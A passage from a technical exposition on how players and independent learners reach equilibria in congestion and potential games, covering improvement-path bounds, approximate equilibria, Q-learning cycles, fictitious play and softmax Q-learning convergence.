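- finding a better neighbouring solution, or confirming that there is none.

Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game fits this pattern. The solutions are profiles, the value is Φ, and the small change is one player's switch. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved that the problem is PLS-complete, so every other PLS problem can be translated into it. A fast algorithm for it would therefore solve every PLS problem quickly. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

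The simplest version of their proof turns a logic puzzle into a game whose players belong to overlapping trios. Each player picks one of two sides, and each trio has a weight w. If all three members of a trio pick the same side, each loses w. This is a congestion game in which each trio has one resource per side, with a delay of 0 for up to two users and w for three. Φ is the total weight of the unanimous trios. A player gains by switching sides exactly when the switch lowers this total, so the equilibria are the local optima of the puzzle.

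PLS-completeness suggests that no algorithm is fast on all these games, but it doesn't establish how long the improvement paths are. The same translation also preserves the long paths of the original puzzle. This shows, without any unproved assumption, that some congestion games have starting profiles from which every equilibrium is exponentially many improving steps away. In these games L is exponential, and no ordering of the moves gives a short path from those profiles. Predicting where the players will end up is also hard, because finding an equilibrium that is reachable from a given start is PSPACE-complete.

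The second elementary bound shows that these paths need delays that span an enormous range. If n players share m resources and all delays are whole numbers from 0 to D, Φ lies between 0 and nmD. Each improving switch lowers Φ by at least 1, so every improvement path has at most nmD steps. The bound is exponential only if D is. A game with very large delays can still have a short description, because a thirty-digit number takes only thirty digits to write. With 50 players, 20 roads and delays of at most 60 whole minutes, no improvement path exceeds 60,000 steps, although the game has about 10⁶⁵ profiles.

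Players who improve one at a time can take many steps to reach an equilibrium, even when one is easy to compute. In a symmetric network congestion game, all players travel between the same two points. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar showed that a central planner can find an equilibrium in polynomial time by replacing each link with n parallel links that carry one player each and have delays d(1), d(2), …, d(n). Sending n players through this network with the least total delay minimises Φ. But Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, proved that some of these games have starting profiles from which every sequence of best replies takes exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium. Independent learners have no planner, so the number of improvement steps matters more for them than the difficulty of the computation.

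### Congestion games with short paths

The bound nmD depends on the units of delay. If the 50 drivers measure delays in seconds instead of minutes, D rises from 60 to 3,600 and the bound from 60,000 to 3.6 million, although the players' choices are the same. Games in which each player uses exactly one resource, such as the road game, are called singleton games, and they have a bound that doesn't depend on the delays. Ackermann and colleagues credit Samuel Ieong and co-authors with proving that players in these games reach equilibrium after at most n²m best replies.

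The proof sorts all the delays dᵣ(k), for every resource r and every number of users k, from smallest to largest and replaces each delay with its rank. There are nm delays, so the ranks run from 1 to at most nm. A player in a singleton game only ever compares one delay with another, so any move that lowers the player's delay also lowers its rank. With ranks in place of delays, Φ is a sum of n ranks, which is at most n × nm = n²m, and each improving move lowers it by at least 1.

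For the 50 drivers on 20 roads, the bound n²m is 50,000, whatever the unit of delay. For the ten drivers on two roads, it is 200, much weaker than the bound of 25 from the potential. If all resources have the same delay function, there are only n different delays to rank, so the bound falls to n², or 100 for the ten drivers.

Ackermann and colleagues extended the argument to players who use several resources at once, provided that each player's options form the bases of a matroid. This means that a player's options all contain the same number of resources and that, for any two options X and Y, the player can replace any resource in X that is not in Y with some resource in Y that is not in X and still have a permitted option. A device that may use any three of twenty channels satisfies the condition, and so does a player that must connect all the points of a network with as few links as possible.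 If each option contains at most k resources, the players reach equilibrium after at most n²mk best replies, or n²k with identical delay functions. The proof works because a best reply can be split into one-for-one swaps, none of which raises the player's delay.

Routes through a network lack this property. A driver may replace one slow link with two fast ones, and must then compare a single delay with a sum. Ranks preserve the order of single delays but not of sums, so the proof fails. Ackermann and colleagues showed that the matroid condition is also necessary in a certain sense. If a type of option set is not a matroid, even after removing options that only add unnecessary resources to another option, then the delays and the overlap between players' resources can be chosen so that some sequences of best replies are exponentially long. In their construction, groups of players act as the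 digits of a binary counter, and their best replies make it count from zero to its highest value.

A designer can therefore check for short improvement paths without knowing any delays. The bound holds for every delay function if the devices choose single channels, or any fixed number of channels from a list, but if they choose routes, whether it holds depends on the delays.

### Stopping at an approximate equilibrium

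A designer may be content with an outcome in which nobody can gain much. Chien and Sinclair (2007), in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, call a profile an ε-equilibrium if no player can cut its cost by more than a fraction ε by switching alone. They let players move only when they can save more than that, and give priority to the player with the largest relative saving. Players then reach an ε-equilibrium within

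(nα / ε) × log(nC)

steps, rounded up, where C is an upper bound on any player's cost. The result has two conditions. All players must have the same options, and one more user may multiply the delay of a resource by at most α.

The proof bounds the fraction by which Φ falls at each step. Φ is at most the sum of all players' costs, so the player with the highest cost bears at least Φ/n. If that player cuts its cost by a fraction ε, Φ falls by at least εΦ/n. The player who moves may have a lower cost, but the conditions limit how much lower. Any other player could have made the same switch at no more than α times the mover's new cost, so the mover's current cost is at least 1/α of the highest. Each step therefore reduces Φ by at least a fraction ε/(αn), so for fixed n, α and ε, the number of steps in which Φ can fall from nC to 1 grows at most logarithmically with C.

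For the 50 drivers, with α = 2, ε = 0.1 and travel times of up to 60 minutes, the bound is about 8,000 steps. Measuring in seconds raises it only to about 12,000, because the bound depends on the logarithm of C. Chien and Sinclair also prove a similar bound when an adversary chooses the order in which players may move, as long as every player gets a chance within each interval of fixed length.

The same class contains games with starting profiles from which every exact equilibrium is exponentially many steps away. The bound depends on stopping early, at an approximate equilibrium, and grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero. If players have different values of ε, those with larger values move only a limited number of times, however small the others' values are, provided that no player's ε is close to 1. But those moves may come late. In one of Chien and Sinclair's examples, a player with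 a larger ε stays put for exponentially many steps while the others improve, and then switches, so a long period without a move is poor evidence that a player has stopped for good.

Both conditions exclude hard cases. Skopalik and Vöcking, in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, showed that finding approximate equilibria is PLS-complete in general congestion games, even if players ignore every switch that does not cut their costs by some fixed factor. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (2011) shows that the problem is just as hard in symmetric games with bounded jumps if delays can be negative, so a designer whose resources yield rewards as well as costs cannot rely on the bound. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) gives a centralized polynomial-time algorithm that needs milder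 restrictions but has a looser goal, which is to reach a state where no player can cut their costs by more than a constant factor by switching.

The hard cases may also be rare. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) argues that small random changes to the costs in these cases make approximate equilibria easy to compute.

### Paths in random potential games

Players in a typical potential game can reach an equilibrium much faster than in the worst case. In *Complexity and Optimality of the Best Response Algorithm in Random Potential Games*, Durand and Gaujal (2016) analysed games with N players and A actions each, where the potential of every profile is an independent random draw. Players take turns checking their best reply and switch to it if they would gain. Reaching a Nash equilibrium takes N × Aᴺ⁻¹ turns in the worst case, but about 1.78N on average. On average,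 the players visit about log N + c different profiles, where c is at most 1.78.

With ten players and two actions each, reaching an equilibrium takes 5,120 turns in the worst case, but about 18 turns and about four profiles on average. With a thousand players, the average number of profiles is still below nine, and it hardly depends on the number of actions.

The number of steps grows logarithmically because a player switches only when it finds a higher potential than the current one. Each time a player checks its alternatives, it sees a fresh batch of random potentials. The kth batch contains the highest value so far with probability roughly 1/k, so the expected number of switches over the first m batches grows like the sum of 1/k, which is about log m. Equilibria are also plentiful in such games. A profile is an equilibrium if its potential beats those of its N(A − 1) neighbours, which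 happens with probability 1/(N(A − 1) + 1). With ten players and two actions, about 93 of the 1,024 profiles are equilibria.

Independent draws are a strong assumption. In a real network, one device's switch usually leaves most of the system's performance unchanged, so the averages don't carry over directly to engineered games. There is some evidence, however, that an exact potential is not essential. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) studies two-player games in which the players' payoffs at each profile are equal with probability p and independent otherwise. For any p above zero, best replies reach a pure equilibrium with probability tending to one as the number of actions grows.

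### What the counts mean for learners

All these bounds count policy changes. A learner may need many rounds before each change to find out which action is better, so a five-step path can take thousands of rounds. The bounds also assume that every switch raises P. A learner with a wrong estimate may make a switch that lowers P, and the players then need further improvements to regain what was lost.

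The players must also move one at a time, which independent learners cannot arrange. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies what happens when all players switch to their best replies at once. It proves that two players with enough actions almost always fall into a cycle of two profiles, and that they do so within 16 rounds with probability at least 99%. Each profile in the cycle combines one player's action from one equilibrium with the other player's action from another. In simulations with three or more players, though, play usually reached an equilibrium quickly, and did so more often as the number of actions grew.

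Exploration can also change the path. A learner measures its actions against opponents who sometimes act at random, so its best reply may differ from the best reply to their intended actions. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) studies best replies to opponents who make mistakes with a vanishingly small probability. In symmetric matroid congestion games, these replies still lead to an equilibrium in polynomially many steps. In other games, such mistakes can make the path exponentially longer or shorter.

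In the games where mistakes lengthen the path, trios of players make decisions by majority vote. Once all three members agree, no single vote affects the decision, so players making ordinary best replies soon stop changing their votes, even if the decision is poor. If the others occasionally make mistakes, each vote can be decisive, and the players continue along an exponentially long path of improvements. In the games where mistakes shorten the path, two players can earn everybody a large reward by both choosing a certain action. Neither gains by choosing it alone, so players making ordinary best replies may never reach the reward and may take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium elsewhere. A tiny chance that the other player chooses the action by mistake is enough to make both switch to it.

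Both constructions rely on ties, in which a player's switch has no effect unless another player makes a mistake. In a generic game, mistakes that are rare enough don't change any best reply, so learners who explore little enough have the same improvement paths, and the same L, as players who never explore.

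## Why simultaneous Q-learners can leave the improvement path

Q-learners that switch actions simultaneously can leave the improvement path, so the following argument does not prove that independent Q-learners reach a pure equilibrium in every finite potential game. The argument is that a learner switches only to an action with a higher estimate, so each switch would raise its payoff and the potential P. The players would then follow an improvement path, which must end at a pure equilibrium.

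When a learner switches to the action with the higher estimated value, its payoff is guaranteed to rise only if no other learner switches at the same time, the estimates reflect what the others are doing now, the others' exploration has not distorted those estimates, and the two actions differ in true value. Independent learners can violate all four conditions.

### Players move at the same time

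In the road game, suppose six of the ten drivers are on the first road and four on the second. Each of the six could cut its delay from 6 to 5 by switching, provided the other drivers stayed where they were. If one of them switches, Φ = −P falls from 31 to its minimum of 30. If all six switch at once, all ten drivers are on the second road with delays of 10, and Φ rises to 55.

In the matching game, players who start at (A, B) and both switch to their best replies alternate between (B, A) and (A, B) forever. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove their result on two-profile cycles using a quantity that does increase in such processes. Each player improves against the other's previous action, so the potential rises or stays level at the profile that combines one player's new action with the other's old one. But the players never play that profile. In the matching game, each such combination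 has a potential of 1, while the profiles the players reach have a potential of 0.

*Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) gives another example, in which players propose interaction frequencies to their neighbours. Best replies always converge when players change their proposals one at a time, but five players who are all neighbours of one another can return to their starting proposals after two rounds if they change them simultaneously.

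One remedy is to move only part of the way towards a best reply. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) points out that full simultaneous updates may cycle, while partial updates with a suitable step size converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in potential games with changing states. That equilibrium need not be pure. Suppose that in the matching game Row plays A with probability 0.9 and Column with probability 0.1, and that each moves a tenth of the way towards its best reply in every round. Row's probability falls to 0.81, then 0.73, and eventually alternates between about 0.47 and 0.53, while Column's is always one minus Row's. The players end up close to the equilibrium in which each flips a coin, so they match in only about half of the rounds.

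### Two learners who never match

Q-learners can make the same swap even though they never see each other's actions. Suppose both players in the matching game are greedy, always taking the action with the higher estimate, and use a constant step size of 0.5. Row starts with estimates of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and Column starts with 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. A mismatch gives a reward of 0, so each player halves its estimate for the action it just played.

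| Round | Row's estimates (A, B) | Column's estimates (A, B) | Actions (Row, Column) | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 | A, B | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 | B, A | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.3 | A, B | 0 |
| 4 | 0.15, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.15 | B, A | 0 |
| 5 | 0.15, 0.125 | 0.125, 0.15 | A, B | 0 |

Each estimate halves every two rounds, so the pattern repeats forever while all four estimates fall to zero. Column plays A in half the rounds, so Row would earn 1/2 on average from either action if it chose at random. But Row plays each action only when Column plays the other. Row's estimates correctly reflect the payoffs it has received, but Row can't tell from them that it could match Column by keeping its action for one more round.

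The same failure can occur when the step size decreases. Suppose both players use a step of 1/(n + 1) on the nth trial of an action, and each starts with an estimate of 0.6 for its preferred action and 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, for the other. After k trials that pay nothing, an estimate is its starting value divided by k + 1. A player's two estimates can never be equal, because √2 is irrational. Column's estimates for A and B always equal Row's for B and A, respectively, so the players always choose different actions. This happens even though both players meet all three conditions under which a single learner's estimates converge against fixed opponents.

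### Breaking the cycle

Different step sizes can break the cycle. If Column uses a step of 0.1 instead of 0.5, its estimate for B falls only to 0.54 after the first mismatch. Column therefore plays B again, just as Row switches to B. They match, their estimates for B rise, and they stay at (B, B).

Random trials can also get the players to match. If both players are epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, each plays its less preferred action in 5% of rounds. They match when exactly one of them does so. The probability of this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 per round, so the first match takes about 10.5 rounds on average. For example, if Column tries A in round 1, the estimates for A rise to 0.8 for Row and 0.75 for Column, and both players then prefer A.

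With inertia, a player sometimes repeats its action even when its estimate for another action is higher. Suppose it does so with probability 1/2. After round 1, both players have a higher estimate for the action they did not play. With probability 1/2, exactly one player switches. The players then match, which raises both players' estimates for the matched action above 0.5. Neither has another estimate above 0.5, so they keep playing that action. If both switch or both repeat their actions, they mismatch again but soon get another chance to match, so with probability one they eventually settle on the same action.

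But breaking one cycle does not prove convergence. If Column's step is 0.4, the cycle continues. With these starting values, a player whose step exceeds 1/6 alternates between its actions as long as it earns nothing. Two players whose steps both exceed 1/6 therefore never match, however different their steps are.

Random trials can also disrupt an agreement. Suppose Column's trial of A in round 1 has led both players to settle on A, with estimates for A just below 1. If Column then tries B once, Row's estimate for A drops to just below 0.5, while its estimate for B is still 0.5. Row therefore switches to B in the next round, but Column has gone back to A, so they mismatch again before returning to (A, A).

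Inertia cannot correct a wrong estimate. A game with one player is a potential game, with the player's own payoff as the potential. Suppose action A gives a payoff of 1 and action B gives 0.5, and a greedy player starts with estimates of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The player chooses B forever, its estimate for B rises towards 0.5, and it never learns that A is better. A convergence proof must therefore show that the estimates become accurate and that the players eventually leave every profile that is not an equilibrium. A proof that the players settle must also show that they eventually stop leaving equilibria.

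### Estimates lag behind the other players

Suppose Row's estimates are sample means. Column has always played A, and Row has tried each action 100 times, so its estimates are 1 for A and 0 for B. Column then switches to B for good, which reverses the true values. If Row is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, it tries B in only 5% of rounds. After t more rounds, its estimates are on average about

100/(100 + 0.95t) for A and 0.05t/(100 + 0.05t) for B,

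which become equal after about 460 rounds. Until then, Row prefers an action that now pays nothing. Whenever it tries B, the players match, but its estimates then send it back to A, and P falls from 1 to 0. With a constant step of 0.1, Row would change its preference after about 20 rounds.

*Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (Leslie and Collins, 2002) addresses this lag by storing each player's mixed strategy separately from its estimates and changing the strategy more slowly. For example, the estimates could use steps of 1/n^0.6 and the strategy steps of 1/n. In round 10,000, the strategy's step is then about 40 times smaller, and the ratio keeps growing. The other players' strategies are therefore almost fixed while a player's estimates adjust, and the paper proves that the estimation errors go to zero with probability one. Plain Q-learning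 cannot separate the two speeds this way, because its action probabilities follow directly from the estimates.

### Other players' trials bias the estimates

Even perfectly accurate estimates can rank actions wrongly for the purposes of the tempting proof. Suppose both players receive the same payoffs, as follows.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1 | −30 |
| Row plays B | 0 | 0.5 |

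Both (A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria. Suppose the players intend to play (A, A), but Column is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and so plays B in 5% of rounds. The true values of Row's actions are then

A: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−30) = −0.55

B: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

Row does better by switching to B, although this lowers the potential of the intended profile from 1 to 0. A would remain Row's best action if Column's ε were below about 0.063. No single threshold works for all games, because a larger penalty requires a smaller ε.

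The bias can also grow with the number of players. If each of ten players deviates from its intended action in 5% of rounds, any given player's nine opponents all play their intended actions in only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of rounds.

### Ties let players drift

Suppose Row tries each of two equally good actions 10,000 times, and each payoff has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two sample means has a standard deviation of √(2/10,000), or about 0.014, and noise alone determines which action looks better. If Row instead kept its current action unless the other looked better by more than 0.05, the chance of a switch would be about 1 in 5,000.

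In a game with an exact potential, a switch between tied actions leaves P unchanged, so players can keep making such switches without raising P. With a generalised ordinal potential, such a switch can lower P. In Game 3, for example, P falls from 3 to 0 when Column switches away from the equilibrium.

Ties are unavoidable at a mixed equilibrium, because all the actions a player uses there have equal value. Leslie and Collins point out that the values therefore give a player no reason to keep to its equilibrium probabilities. In their later paper on individual Q-learning, they conclude that learners who choose actions by value cannot generally play at a Nash equilibrium.

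### Shapley's game

The standard example of Q-learners that oscillate is a variant of rock–paper–scissors that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays C | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In every cell, at least one player receives 0 and could get 1 by switching. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium and cannot be a potential game. At its only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3.

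Leslie and Collins cite Cowan's proof that, under smooth dynamics in which players gradually adjust towards softmax replies, the equilibrium is unstable and surrounded by a stable cycle when the temperature is low enough. *Reinforcement learning in games* (Leslie, 2004) shows individual Q-learning failing to converge in this game, but converging when the players learn at different rates. The example rules out a general convergence theorem for Q-learning at all temperatures, but it isn't evidence that Q-learning oscillates in potential games.

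### Fictitious play in coordination games

In fictitious play, each player observes the others' actions and chooses a best reply to their past frequencies. These players have more information than independent Q-learners, but their beliefs can also be out of date. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1995) gives a two-player game in which such players never coordinate, although every matching pair of actions is a strict equilibrium.

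Two groups of academics each announce one of three doctrines, A, B or C, in one of two variants. Each group gets 24 if both announce the same variant of the same doctrine, and 6 if they announce different variants of the same doctrine. If the doctrines differ, a group gets 18 for announcing B against A, C against B, or A against C, and nothing otherwise. Two extra actions start the process and break ties, and the groups never use them after round 2.

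The groups soon fall into a squabble over A, in which they choose different variants and swap them every round. Over two rounds, each variant of A would have earned 24 + 6 = 30 against the opponent's actions, while each variant of B would have earned 18 + 18 = 36. B catches up by 6 points every two rounds until both groups switch to B, but they choose different variants of it. They later switch to C in the same way, and then back to A. If tₖ is the length of the kth squabble, then

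tₖ₊₂ = 6tₖ₊₁ − 5tₖ.

The first three run for 2, 14 and 74 rounds, and each later one is about five times as long as the one before. The frequencies never settle, and each group earns 6 per round instead of 24.

A single best reply by one player would lead to an equilibrium from any profile, so the game is weakly acyclic and L, the length of the longest shortest path to an equilibrium, is 1. But it is not a potential game, because the profiles (B, A), (B, C), (A, C), (A, B), (C, B) and (C, A) form an improvement cycle in which each mover's payoff rises from 0 to 18.

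In a revised version of the paper, Foster and Young (1996) note that a slight change in payoffs, or a single deviation by one player, would end the squabbles in this example. They add a more robust example in which two people choose seats on a merry-go-round with an odd number of positions, at least seven. Each most wants to sit next to the other, but they can end up chasing each other around the circle forever. This game is not a potential game either, since each step of the chase raises the mover's payoff from 4 to 5.

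Fictitious play does better in games with an exact potential. Best replies in these games are the same as if every player received P, and Monderer and Shapley proved that the frequencies converge to equilibrium when players have identical interests. The players can still earn less than they would in that equilibrium. In the matching game, suppose Row starts as if it had seen Column play A once and B 1.5 times, while Column starts as if it had seen Row play A 1.5 times and B once. They play (B, A), then (A, B), and alternate forever. Their frequencies tend to 1/2, as they would if both players flipped coins, which is an equilibrium, but they never match instead of matching half the time. Leslie cites an earlier two-action example by Fudenberg and Kreps in which the frequencies converge but average payoffs do not converge to equilibrium payoffs.

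Foster and Young showed that players in coordination games eventually settle on an equilibrium with probability one if they forget old rounds and best-reply to a random sample of at most half of the rounds they remember. Forgetting without random sampling isn't enough. Sela and Herreiner (1999) showed in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* that players with bounded recall may fail to coordinate with others of the same type. In the matching game, two players who remember only the last round can swap actions forever.

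Arslan and Yüksel took the failure of fictitious play as a sign that plain Q-learning was unlikely to be proved convergent in all weakly acyclic games, even those with only two players. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, likewise notes that players who each run a standard reinforcement rule independently are not guaranteed to reach a pure equilibrium in multi-player weakly acyclic games.

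### The uncoupled-dynamics theorem

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no such rule is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Independent Q-learning is uncoupled, so it has no such guarantee across all games, but the theorem does not rule out convergence in the narrower class of potential games.

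One of Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs uses three players in a ring, each with two actions. Each player wants to mismatch the next one, and at the only equilibrium all three play each action with probability 1/2. Suppose player 1 alone shifts its probability slightly away from 1/2. A small change to player 3's payoffs would make this new position the equilibrium, so a rule that always converges would have to leave player 1 at rest there. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at rest there in the original game. The same argument applies to the other two players, so a player's own deviation from 1/2 does not move that player back. The matrix that describes how the strategies move near the equilibrium therefore has a zero diagonal, and its eigenvalues sum to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, as Hart and Mas-Colell require for stability.

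The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on the current strategies, and it requires them to converge in every game in a family of neighbouring games. The ring game has no pure equilibrium, and neither does any game close enough to it, so none of the games in this proof is a potential game. In finite potential games, uncoupled players can reach a pure equilibrium by following an improvement path, since each needs to know only its own payoffs and the others' current actions.

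Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player potential games among the families where some uncoupled rules converge. They explain that in such families, one player's payoffs contain information about another's. With an exact potential, Row's payoffs determine how Column's gain from a switch varies with Row's action, but not the overall size of that gain. Donmez and Sayin (2024) report that learners that observe only their own payoffs converge to a quantal response equilibrium in potential games whose payoffs are sums of two-player payoffs.

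Randomness and a little memory also avoid the impossibility. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a rule that reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one in every finite game that has one. A player repeats its action if everyone played the same profile in the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise, it chooses uniformly at random. Players must see everyone's actions and know their own payoffs, and the search can be extremely slow. With ten players, three actions each and one equilibrium, two consecutive random draws must both hit the equilibrium out of 59,049 profiles, which takes about 3.5 billion rounds on average.

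### Assumptions that close the gaps

Proofs of convergence change the learning rule or add assumptions to deal with each gap.

| Gap | Assumption or change to the rule | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Players move at the same time | Inertia, so that sometimes only one player switches | Arslan and Yüksel |
| Estimates lag behind the other players | Every player keeps its baseline policy through a long exploration phase | Arslan and Yüksel |
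| Estimates lag behind the other players | Estimates change on a faster timescale than policies | Leslie and Collins; *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* |
| Other players' trials bias the estimates | Exploration is positive but below a bound that depends on the game | Arslan and Yüksel |
| Other players' trials bias the estimates | Players see the others' actions and estimate a value for each profile | Chapman and colleagues |
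| Ties let players drift | A player keeps its policy if its estimate is within a small tolerance of the best | Arslan and Yüksel |
| Ties let players drift | Softmax choice, with a quantal response equilibrium as the goal | Leslie and Collins |

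## Softmax Q-learning and convergence near an equilibrium

The convergence theory for softmax learners doesn't rely on improvement paths. All players can adjust at the same time, and none has to keep its strategy fixed while another estimates payoffs. However, they converge only to a quantal response equilibrium and never stop exploring.

### Dividing the step by the action's probability

The individual Q-learner of Leslie and Collins uses softmax choice at a fixed temperature τ. Let x(a) be the probability with which it currently plays action a. After playing a, it sets

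Q(a) := Q(a) + (step / x(a)) × (payoff − Q(a))

and leaves its other estimates alone. The step shrinks from round to round and meets the two summation conditions. Dividing it by a small probability can give a number above 1, which would carry the estimate past the payoff it is moving towards. Leslie assumed in his thesis that the estimates stay bounded all the same. Donmez and Sayin (2024), in *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations*, guarantee it by capping the divided step at 1. Bounded estimates keep every probability above some positive floor, so the cap stops mattering once the steps are small enough.

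The learner plays a with probability x(a), so the expected change in Q(a) in one round is

x(a) × (step / x(a)) × (r(a) − Q(a)) = step × (r(a) − Q(a)),

where r(a) is the expected payoff of a against the others' current strategies. On average, every estimate covers the same fraction of the distance to its target, however rarely the learner plays the action. Under the ordinary rule the factor x(a) does not cancel, and the estimates of popular actions move faster.

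The difference can change what a player does. At τ = 0.2, the matching game has a quantal response equilibrium in which both players choose A with probability 0.993, and their estimates are 0.993 for A and 0.007 for B. Suppose Row starts with both estimates too high by 1, at 1.993 and 1.007. Softmax depends only on the gap between them, so Row still plays A with probability 0.993. With the division, both estimates fall at the same average rate, so this probability stays the same. Without it, the estimate for A falls about 140 times as fast at first, and Row drifts towards B even though B's expected payoff is almost zero.

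Leslie credits dividing the step by the action's probability to Fudenberg and Levine, who reasoned that a learner rarely updates an unpopular action, so each update must be larger. This makes the estimates noisier. If the step is 0.005 and Row plays an action with probability 0.007, a single payoff moves that action's estimate about 70% of the way to that payoff.

A learner that uses sample means does something similar. Its step size for an action is 1 divided by the number of times it has tried that action, which equals 1/n divided by the action's frequency over the first n rounds. *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* studies players who use such counts, in games with any number of players. But the frequency over all past rounds lags behind the current probability, so the estimates for different actions update at equal speeds only once play has settled.

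### The limiting equation

When the steps are small, many rounds pass before the estimates change much, and the noise largely averages out. The estimates then stay close to a solution of

dq/dt = r(x) − q, with x = softmax(q/τ).

Each player has its own copy of this equation, in which q lists the player's estimates and r(x) lists the expected payoffs of its actions when the others play x. Time t is the sum of the step sizes so far. With step sizes of 1/n, t is about ln n after n rounds, so a million rounds amount to about 14 units of time. The system is at rest when q = r(x) for every player. Each player's strategy is then a softmax response to the others' strategies, so x is a quantal response equilibrium.

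The same motion can be written in terms of strategies. Softmax choice means that ln x(a) = q(a)/τ − ln Z, where Z is the sum in the softmax formula and is the same for all of a player's actions. Differentiating gives

d ln x(a)/dt = (1/τ) × [dq(a)/dt − Σ_b x(b) dq(b)/dt].

Now replace dq/dt by r − q, and q(a) by τ ln x(a) + τ ln Z. The terms with Z cancel, which leaves

(dx(a)/dt) / x(a) = (1/τ) × [r(a) − Σ_b x(b) r(b)] − [ln x(a) − Σ_b x(b) ln x(b)].

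Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) study this equation in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* and call it smooth Q-learning. They multiply the first bracket by β and the second by α, so the temperature is α/β. Individual Q-learning has β = 1/τ and α = 1. They keep α below 1, but scaling both coefficients by the same factor changes only the speed of the motion.

The first bracket raises the probability of actions with a higher payoff than the player's average, and the second pulls the probabilities back towards equality. The equation no longer contains the estimates, so two players with the same probabilities change them in the same way, even if one overestimates the value of every action by 1.

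### A quantity that never falls

Let P(x) be the expected potential when the players draw their actions independently from their strategies. The entropy of player i's strategy is H(xᵢ) = −Σ_a xᵢ(a) ln xᵢ(a). It is 0 if the player always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum, ln m, if the player chooses equally among m actions. Define

F(x) = P(x) + τ Σᵢ H(xᵢ).

In a game with an exact potential, player i's payoff differs from P only by a term that i's own action does not affect. If player i moves a little probability from action b to action a, P(x) therefore changes at the rate rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b). Counting the entropy as well, F changes at the rate gᵢ(a) − gᵢ(b), where

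gᵢ(a) = rᵢ(a) − τ ln xᵢ(a).

In this notation the equation for the strategies becomes

dxᵢ(a)/dt = (1/τ) × xᵢ(a) × [gᵢ(a) − ḡᵢ],

where ḡᵢ is the average of gᵢ under player i's own probabilities. Multiplying each of these changes by its effect on F and adding them up gives

dF/dt = (1/τ) Σᵢ Σ_a xᵢ(a) [gᵢ(a) − ḡᵢ]².

The inner sum is the variance of gᵢ, so F never falls. F is constant only if, for every player i, gᵢ is the same for all of that player's actions. Then xᵢ(a) is proportional to exp(rᵢ(a)/τ), and the players are at a quantal response equilibrium.

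For example, suppose both players in the matching game choose A with probability 0.6 and τ = 0.2. The potential rises at a rate of 0.057 and the entropy term falls at 0.023, so F rises at 0.034, which matches the variance formula.

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that F also rises in this way for weighted potentials and for players with different temperatures, when each player's entropy is suitably weighted. They conclude that the solutions converge to a connected set of quantal response equilibria.

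The players move simultaneously here, which ruined the argument from improvement paths. The matching game shows why it now does no harm. Let p and q be the probabilities with which Row and Column play A. If Row changes p by u and Column changes q by v, the expected potential changes by

(2q − 1)u + (2p − 1)v + 2uv.

The first two terms are the changes each player would cause by moving alone, and the last is the additional effect of moving together. At (A, B), p = 1 and q = 0. If both players switch completely, u = −1 and v = 1, and the change is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, because the players still mismatch. If each moves by only 0.01, the change is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0002. The joint effect is quadratic in the step size, so it vanishes relative to the individual gains as the steps shrink.

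The calculation requires the potential to match the size of each gain. An ordinal potential matches only the direction, which does not determine how a player ranks its actions against a mixed strategy. Suppose Row earns 10 instead of 1 for matching on A. The matching game's original potential is still an ordinal potential. But if Column plays A with probability 0.4, Row's expected payoff from A rises from 0.4 to 4, while its expected payoff from B stays at 0.6. Row therefore moves towards A, which lowers the expected value of that potential. So the finite improvement property alone is not enough for this proof.

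For games without a potential, Leonardos and Piliouras give a weaker guarantee, which limits each player's total regret but allows strategies that never settle. Total regret is the player's shortfall in payoff, with the value of exploration included, against the best fixed strategy in hindsight. It stays below a bound that is constant over time and grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

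### The matching game at different temperatures

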